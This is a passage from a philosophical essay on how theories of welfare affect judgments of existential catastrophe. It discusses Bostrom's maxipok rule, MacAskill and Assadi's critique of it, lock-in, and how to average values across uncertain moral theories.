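| Immediate extinction | 100% lost | 100% lost | 100% lost |
| Pandemic | 60% lost | 60% lost | 60% lost |
| Gift of the stars | 162% gained | 29% lost | 82% lost |
| Ban on designed beings | 68% lost | 4% gained | 54% gained |

The agreement about the pandemic doesn't depend on the particular values. The pandemic multiplies the probability of every surviving future by 0.4, so it multiplies any expected value by 0.4, as long as the scale puts extinction at 0. People who study only threats of this kind can ignore theories of welfare if they expect survival to be good on the whole. They need a theory when an event changes which future the survivors get. A real pandemic might do that too, for example by making the survivors more likely to live under a dictatorship.

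### A wealthy civilisation without consciousness

Theories of welfare differ on Bostrom's civilisation of unconscious machines. He counts it as a flawed realisation, but says only that there would "arguably" be nobody there who mattered morally.

For a hedonist, a future of machines that feel neither pleasure nor suffering is worth 0. An event that made this future certain would therefore destroy 100% of the expected value, as extinction would.

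A desire theorist first has to decide whether something without consciousness can have desires. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a view on which a preference is whatever helps to explain the behaviour of an intelligent, goal-directed system. On that view, machines could clearly have preferences, whether or not they are conscious. Their designers could also give them preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Suppose that, without a machine takeover, humanity would certainly have a future worth 60. A desire theorist who counts every such preference might value the machines' civilisation at 100, and so see the takeover as a gain of two-thirds. But if only desires for things that really appeal to someone count, as Heathwood suggests, and nothing can appeal to a machine that feels nothing,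 then the machines' civilisation is worth 0 and the takeover loses all 60.

Objective list theorists divide in much the same way. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. The machines feel no pleasure, but they might achieve a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas on which the best achievements come from meeting difficult goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans, which doesn't require feeling anything. On a hybrid theory, however, an achievement benefits only someone who appreciates it, so the machines would not benefit from theirs.

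Anyone who names desire theory or the objective list therefore also has to say whether a being must be conscious to benefit from the goods the theory recognises. Philosophers who think mainly about human lives can easily leave this out, because the people they discuss are conscious.

Bostrom also describes milder cases. Consciousness might survive, but in much smaller amounts than a better use of resources would have produced. Or there might be vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. A hedonist can treat these as partial losses. If the machines produced a twentieth of the pleasure the lost future would have contained, the loss would be 95%.

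### Measuring pleasure

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, a hedonist has to estimate how intense the pleasures of each future would be and how long they would last. Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect designed minds to feel far more pleasure than humans. Human pleasure evolved to motivate behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce. We enjoy food less once we are full, and boredom and tolerance dull most other pleasures. A designer could remove these limits. If people felt real pleasure for a tenth of their lives and bliss machines felt equally intense pleasure all the time, that difference alone would give the values of 10 and 100.

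Machines might also feel more intense pleasure than humans do. An animal can lose every chance of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but it can't gain anything comparable from a single meal or mating. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains much stronger than our best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineered minds could have pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad. They also consider bliss that no human brain could produce, though they call this more speculative.

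It is less clear how to measure duration. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of an experience should mean clock time or felt time, the time it seems to take. The difference is negligible for most human purposes, but computers could run a mind thousands of times faster than a brain. If an emulation ran a thousand times as fast as we do and had 5 units of pleasure in each year it experienced, it would get 5,000 units per calendar year by felt time and 5 by clock time. Shulman and Bostrom think felt time is the right measure, and Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁴ years also uses it. If clock time were the right measure, running minds fast would be very wasteful, because the hardware for one fast mind could support about a thousand slow ones.

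Comparing the intensity of two people's experiences is not so hard in principle. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) explains that a hedonist can appeal to similarities between their brain states. But a bliss machine might have nothing much like a brain, so there may be no similar states to compare. The Global Priorities Institute also raises the possibility that consciousness comes in degrees, so that two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are. A hedonist would then have to decide whether the less conscious pain matters less.

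In the four-futures example, these difficulties affect the size of the hedonist's gain more than whether there is a gain. With the human future worth 10, the gift of the stars raises expected value by 162%. The increase would be 217% if the human future were worth 1, and 50% if it were worth 50. The hedonist would see a loss only if the human future were more pleasant than the machines' future, which could happen if the machines turned out to feel very little or nothing.

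### Comparing desires between people

Desire theorists have a harder problem, because they must compare the strength of different beings' desires. Some comparisons between people are obviously correct. Greaves and Lederman observe that the actual world is better for either of them than it was for the average slave in ancient Rome. Someone who gives $5 to provide a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region loses less than the child can expect to gain. A theory of well-being that couldn't accommodate such facts would be very implausible.

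The difficulty is that each person's preferences form a separate ranking, and nothing in one ranking connects it to another. In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Robert Williams uses a simple model of choice to show why behaviour can't supply the connection. Here is a version with numbers. Ann's desires for three ways of spending an evening, and Bob's for the same three, have these strengths:

| | Ann | Bob |
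|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0 | −200 |
| Going for a walk | 4 | −160 |
| Going for a run | 10 | −100 |

Ann and Bob would both rather run than walk, and rather walk than watch television. Suppose each is offered a walk or a coin toss between a run and television. For Ann, the walk is worth 4 and the coin toss is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, so she takes the coin toss. For Bob, the walk is worth −160 and the coin toss is worth (−100 − 200) / 2 = −150, so he does too. Bob's numbers are Ann's multiplied by 10, minus 200, and a change of this kind never affects which option has the highest expected value. So Ann and Bob would make the same choices, even though Ann likes or doesn't mind everything on offer and Bob hates all of it.

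The strength of the bliss machines' desires could change whether the gift of the stars is an existential catastrophe. The desire theorist in the example valued the machines' future at 30. If their desires were a third as strong, that future would be worth 10. The expected value would then fall from 42 to 19.5, a loss of 54%, and with α at 50% the event would now count as a catastrophe. The machines would behave the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell which value was right by watching what they chose.

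One response is to give everyone's preferences equal weight by putting them on a scale of the same size. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might then count as much as a complex mind. They also object that the method ignores the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something.

Another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, relies on what philosophers call extended preferences, which Greaves and Lederman examine at length. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. A complete set of these extended preferences would rank one person's situation against another's, which is what desire theorists need. Greaves and Lederman think that people do have extended preferences,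 since we understand what it means to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

Greaves and Lederman still doubt that extended preferences can save the theory. Harsanyi thought everyone would have the same extended preferences if fully informed and rational, but they see no good reason to believe this. If people's extended preferences differ, the theorist has to combine them into a single ranking. Greaves and Lederman argue that this ranking will either conflict with what people prefer for their own lives or leave a huge number of comparisons unsettled, unless the theorist accepts some very odd claims about how preferences determine what is better for people.

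Williams thinks that felt pleasure and pain make it possible to compare the strength of different people's desires. How good or bad something feels to a person is rationally connected to how strongly they want or dread it. Ann and Bob make the same choices, but Bob is miserable on his runs, and his misery is part of what makes his desire to run weaker than Ann's. This seems close to how we ordinarily judge one another.

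A desire theorist who took this approach might have to revise the table substantially. Beings who feel almost nothing could hardly have the very strong desires that made their future worth 100, while the bliss machines feel so much that they might want their bliss very strongly. If the joyless beings' future were worth 10 and the machines' future 90, the gift of the stars would raise expected value from 49 to 62.5, a gain of 28%. The desire theorist would then agree with the hedonist that the event was good. So how one measures desires can matter as much as the decision to count them.

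### Weighing the items on a list

Objective list theorists can compare people's welfare by looking at their circumstances, such as what they know and who their friends are. The main problem for these theorists is weighing the items on the list against each other. Shulman and Bostrom note that objective list theories vary a great deal in which items they include and how much weight they give them.

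Rough weights are sometimes enough. The objective list theorist in the example valued the bliss machines' future at 5 and found a loss of 82%. If pleasure deserved four times as much weight, so that the machines' future was worth 20, the loss would be 36 / 55, or 65%. The loss would fall below 50% only if the machines' future were worth more than about 35, seven times the original figure. The desire theorist's conclusion is less robust, because it would change if the machines' value fell from 30 to below about 13.

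An objective list can also favour machines over humans. The machines in the example score badly because they only feel, but Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that would do better than people on almost every item. These minds could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right. They could sustain more and deeper friendships for much longer, and pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. An objective list theorist who thinks it important to create good new lives might regard a ban on such minds as an existential catastrophe, much as the hedonist regards the ban on bliss machines.

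### Fixing values by gambles

An objective list theorist can give numbers like 100 and 5 a meaning, even though nobody has a unit for adding friendship to knowledge. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, do this with a standard method from decision theory. They set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future", one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which a guarantee of that future is as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

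An objective list theorist can compare a future of bliss machines with the best feasible future, represented here by rich human lives, without deciding how many units of friendship equal a unit of pleasure. A guarantee of bliss machines seems much worse to her than a 50% chance of rich human lives, and still worse than a 20% chance. She finds the guarantee and a 5% chance equally good, so if rich human lives are worth 100, the machines' future is worth 5.

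The same method shows how extreme some of the invented values are. The hedonist values rich human lives at 10 and bliss machines at 100, so they must think a guaranteed future of love, discovery and art is no better than a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of bliss machines. Some hedonists would accept this, but others might decide that 10 was too low.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the method measures which prospect is better, not which one people should choose. Someone could think the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. The method also works only for people whose rankings meet certain conditions. For example, they must be able to compare any two prospects, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views fail these conditions.

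Gambles also may not measure *amounts* of welfare. Greaves and Lederman call the assumption that they do "Bernoulli's hypothesis", and report that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested it, while John Broome and Greaves have defended it. A cautious hedonist might agree that a future of bliss machines contains ten times as much pleasure as the human future, but refuse to risk the human future for anything less than a 50% chance of the machines. By the method of gambles, the human future is then worth 50. The gift of the stars would raise expected value by 50%, from 45 to 67.5, compared with 162% for a hedonist who measures value by the amount of pleasure.

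The value from the gambles seems better suited to Greaves's test, which compares prospects with uncertain outcomes. Expected value is a poor guide to such prospects unless the values being averaged reflect how the evaluator ranks risks. Greaves adds that people who reject expected value altogether can substitute their own way of evaluating uncertain prospects.

### When value is a product of factors

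An objective list theorist also has to decide how the goods combine. Adding them up is simplest, but then a great deal of one good can make up for the complete absence of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be closer to a product of these goods than a sum. A world of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it had no diversity, and so could a world of happy, very diverse engineered drones, because none of them were free.

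They illustrate this with a toy model. Each of several factors gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and each factor independent of the others, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. Each factor averages 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the product halves with every factor added. With five factors it is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. A single low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

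The fraction of expected value lost depends heavily on whether one adds or multiplies the factors. Suppose a permanent regime cuts the expected score for freedom from 0.5 to 0.025 and leaves the other four factors unchanged. Expected value falls by 95% for someone who multiplies the five scores, but by only 19%, from 0.5 to 0.405, for someone who averages them. Although both use the same list and weight its items equally, only the person who multiplies would call the regime an existential catastrophe for any α from 50% to 90%.

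Hedonists have only one item on their list, but if they add up everyone's pleasure, the total is still a product of several factors, namely the number of beings, the length of their lives and the average intensity of what they feel. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that a total utilitarian could value a future of cosmic size at almost nothing if it contained the wrong kind of beings. For a hedonist, Bostrom's unconscious civilisation is such a future, because its members feel nothing and the intensity is therefore zero.

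The figure of 0.03 depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent. But a society that respects freedom may also be more likely to discover things and to treat its members well. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value of their product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high. The real relationship between the factors is probably somewhere between these two cases.

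People can use gambles to check whether they accept the product view. On that view, the earlier example of a future with five excellent scores and one of 0.03 is worth 0.021, while a future at the model's 99.9th percentile for five factors is worth 0.48. Since 0.021 / 0.48 is about 0.04, someone who multiplies the scores must think that a guarantee of the first future is no better than a gamble with a 4% chance of the second and a 96% chance of extinction. This is easy to believe if the low score is for consciousness, but much harder if it is for diversity.

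## Whether futures divide sharply into catastrophes and successes

Someone who calculates a future's value by multiplying its goods can see a single flaw as the loss of almost everything, while someone who averages them sees only a partial loss. How much such disagreements matter depends on how common partial losses are. Suppose every likely future is worth either 0 to 2 or 98 to 100. Moving humanity from the low group to the high one adds at least 96, and no change within a group adds more than 2. Almost everything at stake then depends on the probability of catastrophe. A definition that leaves "value" open then does little harm, provided people agree on which futures belong in which group.

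If likely futures are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, futures worth 55 and 95 might both count as successes. Anyone who tracked only the probability of catastrophe would miss the 40-unit difference between them. To notice it, they would need a theory of value that covers successes as well as catastrophes.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Bostrom thinks the losses from existential catastrophe are so large that preventing it should dominate our decisions whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He proposes maxipok, the rule that we should make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. Any outcome without existential catastrophe counts as OK, regardless of how good it is. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, since people have other moral aims too. He wants it to stop altruists from spreading their efforts over many projects that do far less good.

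William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for Forethought. They quote Bostrom's comment that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He accepts that the concept is less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously.

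To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi split the impact of an action into two parts. Let P(x) be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take action x, and K(x) the expected value of the future if we take x and avoid catastrophe. P(b) and K(b) are the same quantities for a baseline in which we waste the time or money. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

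[P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)].

The first term is the *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1, the two parts are

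- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

and the total is −0.04. Maxipok recommends the government even though it makes the expected future worse. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

On Greaves's test, forming the government destroys about 4% of expected value, so it is far from an existential catastrophe. The 5% loss also depends on a theory of welfare. A hedonist who expected people to be just as happy under the government would put that loss at 0 and the total at +0.01. An objective list theorist who thought the loss of liberty made the future 20% worse would put the total at −0.19. They disagree about whether to form the government only because they disagree about the trajectory impact, which the rule leaves out.

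MacAskill and Assadi attack a precise version of Bostrom's rule, though they don't claim he meant it to be exact. In this version, for the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This would follow, with a few modest assumptions, from a claim they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and nothing we do could produce an outcome in between.

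MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for the claim that futures divide sharply into catastrophes and successes. The claim looks doubtful at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between.

### Whether good societies converge

Bostrom suggested in the same comment that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a planet captures objects that come close enough and the rest escape. If any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%, few futures would end up in the middle.

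The dictator is a problem for this argument too, because he might learn what is good and not care. If knowing what is good would change his aims, he might avoid learning it to keep his current ones. Evolutionary and competitive pressures might push societies towards a single form, but MacAskill and Assadi expect future people to understand those pressures well enough to cooperate in resisting them.

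A better argument for convergence starts from wealth. People's desire for personal comfort levels off as they get richer, while their desire to do good may not. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

1,000 × ln(*x*) + 0.001 × *y*,

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. An extra unit spent on herself adds 1,000 / *x*, which falls to 0.001 when *x* reaches a million. With less than a million units, she spends everything on herself. With a trillion, she still spends only a million on herself and gives the other 99.9999% to moral aims, even though she cares about them very little. If future people are rich enough, a weak wish to do good might therefore direct almost all the resources in reach.

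MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't level off. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. A person who wants to be the richest alive needs only enough to stay ahead of everyone else, but many people with that desire could compete for resources without end. Moral desires can also be mistaken. For example, people might fill galaxies with temples to their god.

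A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the summary that MacAskill and Assadi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a further argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, but aren't sure what that is, should move closer to agreement as they share evidence. The commenter admits that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of information will settle their dispute. Even if people did agree, they might be wrong, and futures would then form a single group, perhaps a mediocre one.

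### Whether value has a low ceiling

If value has a low ceiling, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive. To them, no future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

Apart from the general problems with a ceiling, this argument works only if the ceiling is at just the right height. If it is too high, surviving futures will vary greatly in how close they come to it, and if it is too low, we may already be near it. If only 5% of all possible value were left to gain, the usual case for giving priority to the far future would disappear.

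Bad futures are another obstacle. If badness has no matching floor, futures could vary enormously on the negative side, and even a tiny chance of the worst ones could make survival bad in expectation. A commenter on the forum thinks large numbers of bad lives are unlikely because people whose lives were worse than death could end them, but takes seriously the possibility that someone would create suffering to threaten altruists. This argument depends on future beings being free to die. Farm animals don't have that freedom, and the designers of digital minds might not allow it.

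### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better

The third argument, which doesn't require convergence or a ceiling, is based on the assumption that the best way of using matter and energy produces far more value than almost any other likely way. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever that use would produce "valorium." They count the best uses as vastly better if the other likely uses with positive value are, on average, less than a thousandth as good. On this assumption, a future full of valorium would be enormously good, and any other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

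Whether futures divide sharply into catastrophes and successes depends on how the best use of resources compares with what people are likely to do, and the evidence on this depends on the theory of welfare. The fact that nearly all *possible* uses of resources are worthless isn't enough to show a sharp divide. General Motors makes cars even though almost no way of arranging matter produces a working one.

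For hedonism, some of the evidence comes from descriptions of extraordinary pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If we take him literally and count "a few" as five, each second of bliss was about 60 million times as good as a second of the life he would have given up. In a preliminary survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

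Research on perception suggests the opposite. Sensations of light, sound and weight roughly follow the Weber–Fechner law, under which each doubling of the physical stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. There is some evidence that pleasure follows a similar pattern. If so, very large inputs would produce only moderately greater pleasure.

Pleasure could level off within one kind of experience, and some kinds could still be far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

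MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to consider two choices. In both, one option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. A hedonist who maximises expected pleasure should take this gamble if the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times as good as the best you have had. In the second choice, the alternative involves no risk. It is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years, and the hedonist should prefer it if the ratio is above about 1,200. MacAskill and Assadi think that in both cases the ten years as good as your best experiences are better, or at least not clearly worse.

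None of this evidence is strong. A ratio of two between someone's best and second-best experiences is far below a thousand, which would take about ten such doublings. But people may refuse the three days only because they can't imagine an experience so good, and human experience may be a poor guide to what designed minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic even on the assumption that hedonism is true.

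Desire theorists face the problem of comparing desires between beings. Suppose a designed being wants a wonderful life a thousand times as strongly as it wants the best kind of life humans have today. On one reading, it would get 1 unit of welfare from the human life, as we do, and 1,000 from the wonderful one. On another, it would get 0.001 from the human life and 1 from the wonderful one. Both readings preserve the ratio, but the wonderful life would be a thousand times better than ours only on the first reading.

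Objective list theorists have even less basis for judging how much better one good is than another. Even if appreciating beauty is good in itself, MacAskill and Assadi don't know how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. A theorist could try the method of gambles and ask whether a 0.1% chance of the deeper appreciation would be better than a guaranteed sunset, but would have to answer by judgement rather than measurement.

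Multiplying the goods on an objective list doesn't necessarily divide futures sharply into catastrophes and successes, even though one low score can make a future nearly worthless. Forethought's toy model multiplies independent random scores. With five factors, about 68% of futures are worth less than a twentieth as much as a future at the 99.9th percentile, about 30% are worth between a twentieth and a half as much, and fewer than 2% are worth more than half. The 30% in the middle contribute about 70% of the expected value, so ignoring the differences among them would miss most of what is at stake.

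If the best uses of resources are vastly better than other uses, the choice of a theory of value matters more. A hedonist might consider bliss machines the best use, while an objective list theorist could regard them as almost worthless. Both would divide futures into two groups, but they would disagree about which futures belong in each. We would then learn very little from a stated probability of existential catastrophe unless we knew which theory it was based on.

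### Dividing the resources

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who produce valorium hold 30% of the resources and nobody else produces much of value, the future achieves about 30% of what it could have. Increasing their share to 31% would add one percentage point, the same gain as cutting extinction risk from 2% to 1% if they were certain to hold everything. But nobody would call a share of 30% instead of 31% an existential catastrophe. Individuals could also divide their own resources between good and wasteful uses.

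One forum commenter believes that the best uses of resources are far better than most others, and expects little value unless a careful process of collective reflection guides humanity. But the commenter also thinks people might use only a share of their resources as that process recommends. The value of the future would then rise roughly in proportion to that share, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp divide between catastrophes and successes.

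Another commenter thinks division could support Bostrom's rule if there were enough groups. Suppose 10,000 equal territories each have an independent 30% chance of being excellent and are otherwise worthless. The excellent share will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%, so nearly all surviving futures will be about equally good. Preventing extinction before the division would therefore matter far more than changing one territory. This is a good reply if the territories are independent, but people could agree on rules before anyone settles space. A rule that raised every territory's chance from 30% to 40% would make the whole future a third better.

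MacAskill and Assadi add that we don't know which of these pictures is right, and uncertainty tends to fill in the middle. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that futures cluster near 0 and 100 or that they fall evenly between them. There is then a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 10 and 90. (This assumes that both possibilities use the same scale. If the best futures were far better in the case where futures cluster, that case would dominate the average.)

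### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Bostrom's rule could be right even if futures don't fall into two groups. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over millions of years, and only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. The forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" for an improvement to the long-term future that doesn't come from preventing existential catastrophe, and such a change must be "sticky" to count. If no change of this kind is sticky, the trajectory impact of every action is close to zero.

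MacAskill and Assadi answer that this argument proves too much. If dictatorships always pass, then a dictatorship can't be an existential catastrophe either. The argument would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would give little reason to worry about artificial intelligence taking over, since machines that had killed every human would still be a civilisation of human origin.

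They also think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could happen, for example, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A government could assign AGI systems to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check their current goals against the originals.

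Settling space could also make an early division of resources permanent. A group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light years away. Defenders could also surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

Shorter-lived events could matter by leading to either kind of lock-in. For example, a dictator might hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and acquire AGI before those 20 years are over.

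A commenter on the forum doubts that AGI would stay fixed, because it would keep learning, and new evidence could change what it thought its goals required or even what its concepts meant. Rational agents also sometimes choose at random, which would give a locked-in society occasional chances to escape. Small chances add up over long periods. A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending in any given century would last 100,000 years on average. To last a billion years on average, it would need a chance of ending of only one in ten million per century.

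Nobody knows whether AGI could make a regime that stable. If it couldn't, the supposedly permanent dictatorships on lists of existential catastrophes would also be temporary, and Bostrom's rule would again be replaced by the narrower one about survival. Either way, the claim that the effect of everything else fades over time is a poor defence of a rule meant to cover more than extinction.

### How often the rule goes wrong

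Maxipok is best defended as a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Cotton-Barratt, who with Ord proposed the definition based on expected value, replied to MacAskill and Assadi on the forum. He says we should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good answers, compared with other rules people might realistically follow, rather than as true or false. He finds the strict claim that futures fall into two groups implausible, and doubts that Bostrom ever held it.

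Cotton-Barratt is more sympathetic to a weaker claim. He suggests that most lock-ins with predictable bad effects on the long-term future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would be without any lock-in. These lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so preventing them would already be part of following the rule. He accepts there would be exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

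Suppose nine out of ten such lock-ins leave 5% of the future's value and the tenth leaves 90%. The average loss is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%, and ignoring the mild lock-ins would miss only 1 of those 86.5 points. But if half of all lock-ins were mild and left 70% of the value, while the other half still left 5%, the average loss would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%, and ignoring the mild ones would miss 15 of those points, or 24% of the loss. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the theory of value. Someone who multiplies the goods on a list will find many lock-ins that destroy over 90% of the value, far more than someone who averages them.

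Another commenter defends the rule on political grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a strong practical reason to keep the rule for dealings between rivals. But the argument works best for extinction, because a government that wanted to rule the world permanently would not accept that its success was a catastrophe.

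Bostrom cares about more than whether an outcome is OK. In the same paper as the rule, he writes that a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth accepting to make the long-term future "slightly more efficient" at producing value, because small inefficiencies add up over astronomical periods. By that reasoning, a permanent 5% loss of value is enormous.

MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long term to work on what they call grand challenges, in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest delaying some permanent decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or with treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. They also want to spread power more widely and encourage moral reflection before any lock-in. Cotton-Barratt objects that they show better actions may exist, but don't give practical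 guidance for finding them or argue that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

Differences of 0.1% in the future's value are also much harder to judge without a theory of welfare than losses of 90%. A law that gave digital minds more freedom and slightly less pleasure might make the future 0.1% better according to an objective list theory and 0.1% worse according to hedonism. People who hold those theories could agree about every effect of the law and still disagree about whether to pass it.

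## Estimating the loss when the right theory is uncertain

Someone who can't decide between hedonism and an objective list theory may still have to vote on the law about digital minds. They could keep both theories, judge how likely each is to be true, and average the results. Suppose they think the objective list theory is 60% likely and hedonism 40% likely, and a change of 0.1% means the same amount of value on both. The law's expected effect is then

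0.6 × 0.1% − 0.4 × 0.1% = +0.02%,

so they should narrowly support it. This is a middle course between leaving "value" open and naming a theory, because it lets an analyst estimate how much an event destroys without first deciding which theory is true.

### The case for averaging

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this method at length. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. Where we can compare choiceworthiness across theories, they think we should choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by its probability.

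Their main argument is that we should treat uncertainty about morality like any other uncertainty. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but if you haven't worked it out, it makes sense to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. Moral truths may be just as fixed, and we can be just as unsure of them. Or suppose a woman is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, but doesn't know whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

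They also warn against giving one theory nearly all the probability. In psychological studies, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and philosophers have no obvious reason to think they are better calibrated about ethics.

### The missing scale

To average two theories, we need to know how much a unit of value on one is worth in units of the other. We can't get this from the theories themselves, because we can multiply all the hedonist's numbers by ten without changing how hedonism ranks any futures or gambles. This rescaling doesn't affect Greaves's test when we apply it to one theory at a time, but it can completely change an average.

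MacAskill and colleagues show that we can't always compare theories by using something they agree about as the unit. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one life as equally valuable on both views. Suppose a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. The drug is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If the patient is 64, the drug is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. The exchange rate depends on which patient we use, and neither rate seems more correct.

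The gift of the stars to the bliss-machine movement shows how much the scale matters. The invented table set each theory's best future at 100 and extinction at 0. If the three theories are equally likely and we take those numbers at face value, the average expected value is

(25 + 46 + 52) / 3 = 41 before the gift, and

(65.5 + 32.5 + 9.25) / 3 = 35.75 afterwards,

a loss of 13%. But a hedonist might say that a universe of bliss is far better than anything a desire theorist or an objective list theorist has in mind. If we multiply the hedonist's values by ten, the averages become

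(250 + 46 + 52) / 3 = 116 before the gift, and

(655 + 32.5 + 9.25) / 3 = 232.25 afterwards,

so the gift doubles expected value. Multiplying by 1.4 would already be enough to turn the loss into a small gain.

Averaging the percentages doesn't avoid the problem, even though they have no units. The gift gains 162% on hedonism and loses 29% and 82% on the other two theories, for an average gain of 17%. Taking this average assumes that immediate extinction would be equally bad on all three theories, which is also a choice of scale. Setting the best futures equal instead gives the opposite answer.

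The pandemic destroys 60% of expected value on every theory, so it also destroys 60% of the average, whatever scale we choose.

### Three views and two options

A normalisation is a rule for putting rival theories on one scale. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several normalisations using three utilitarian views that they treat as equally likely: one where value has no bounds, one where it has a ceiling and a floor, and one where it has only a ceiling. They call the small, happy civilisation around our sun "common-sense utopia".

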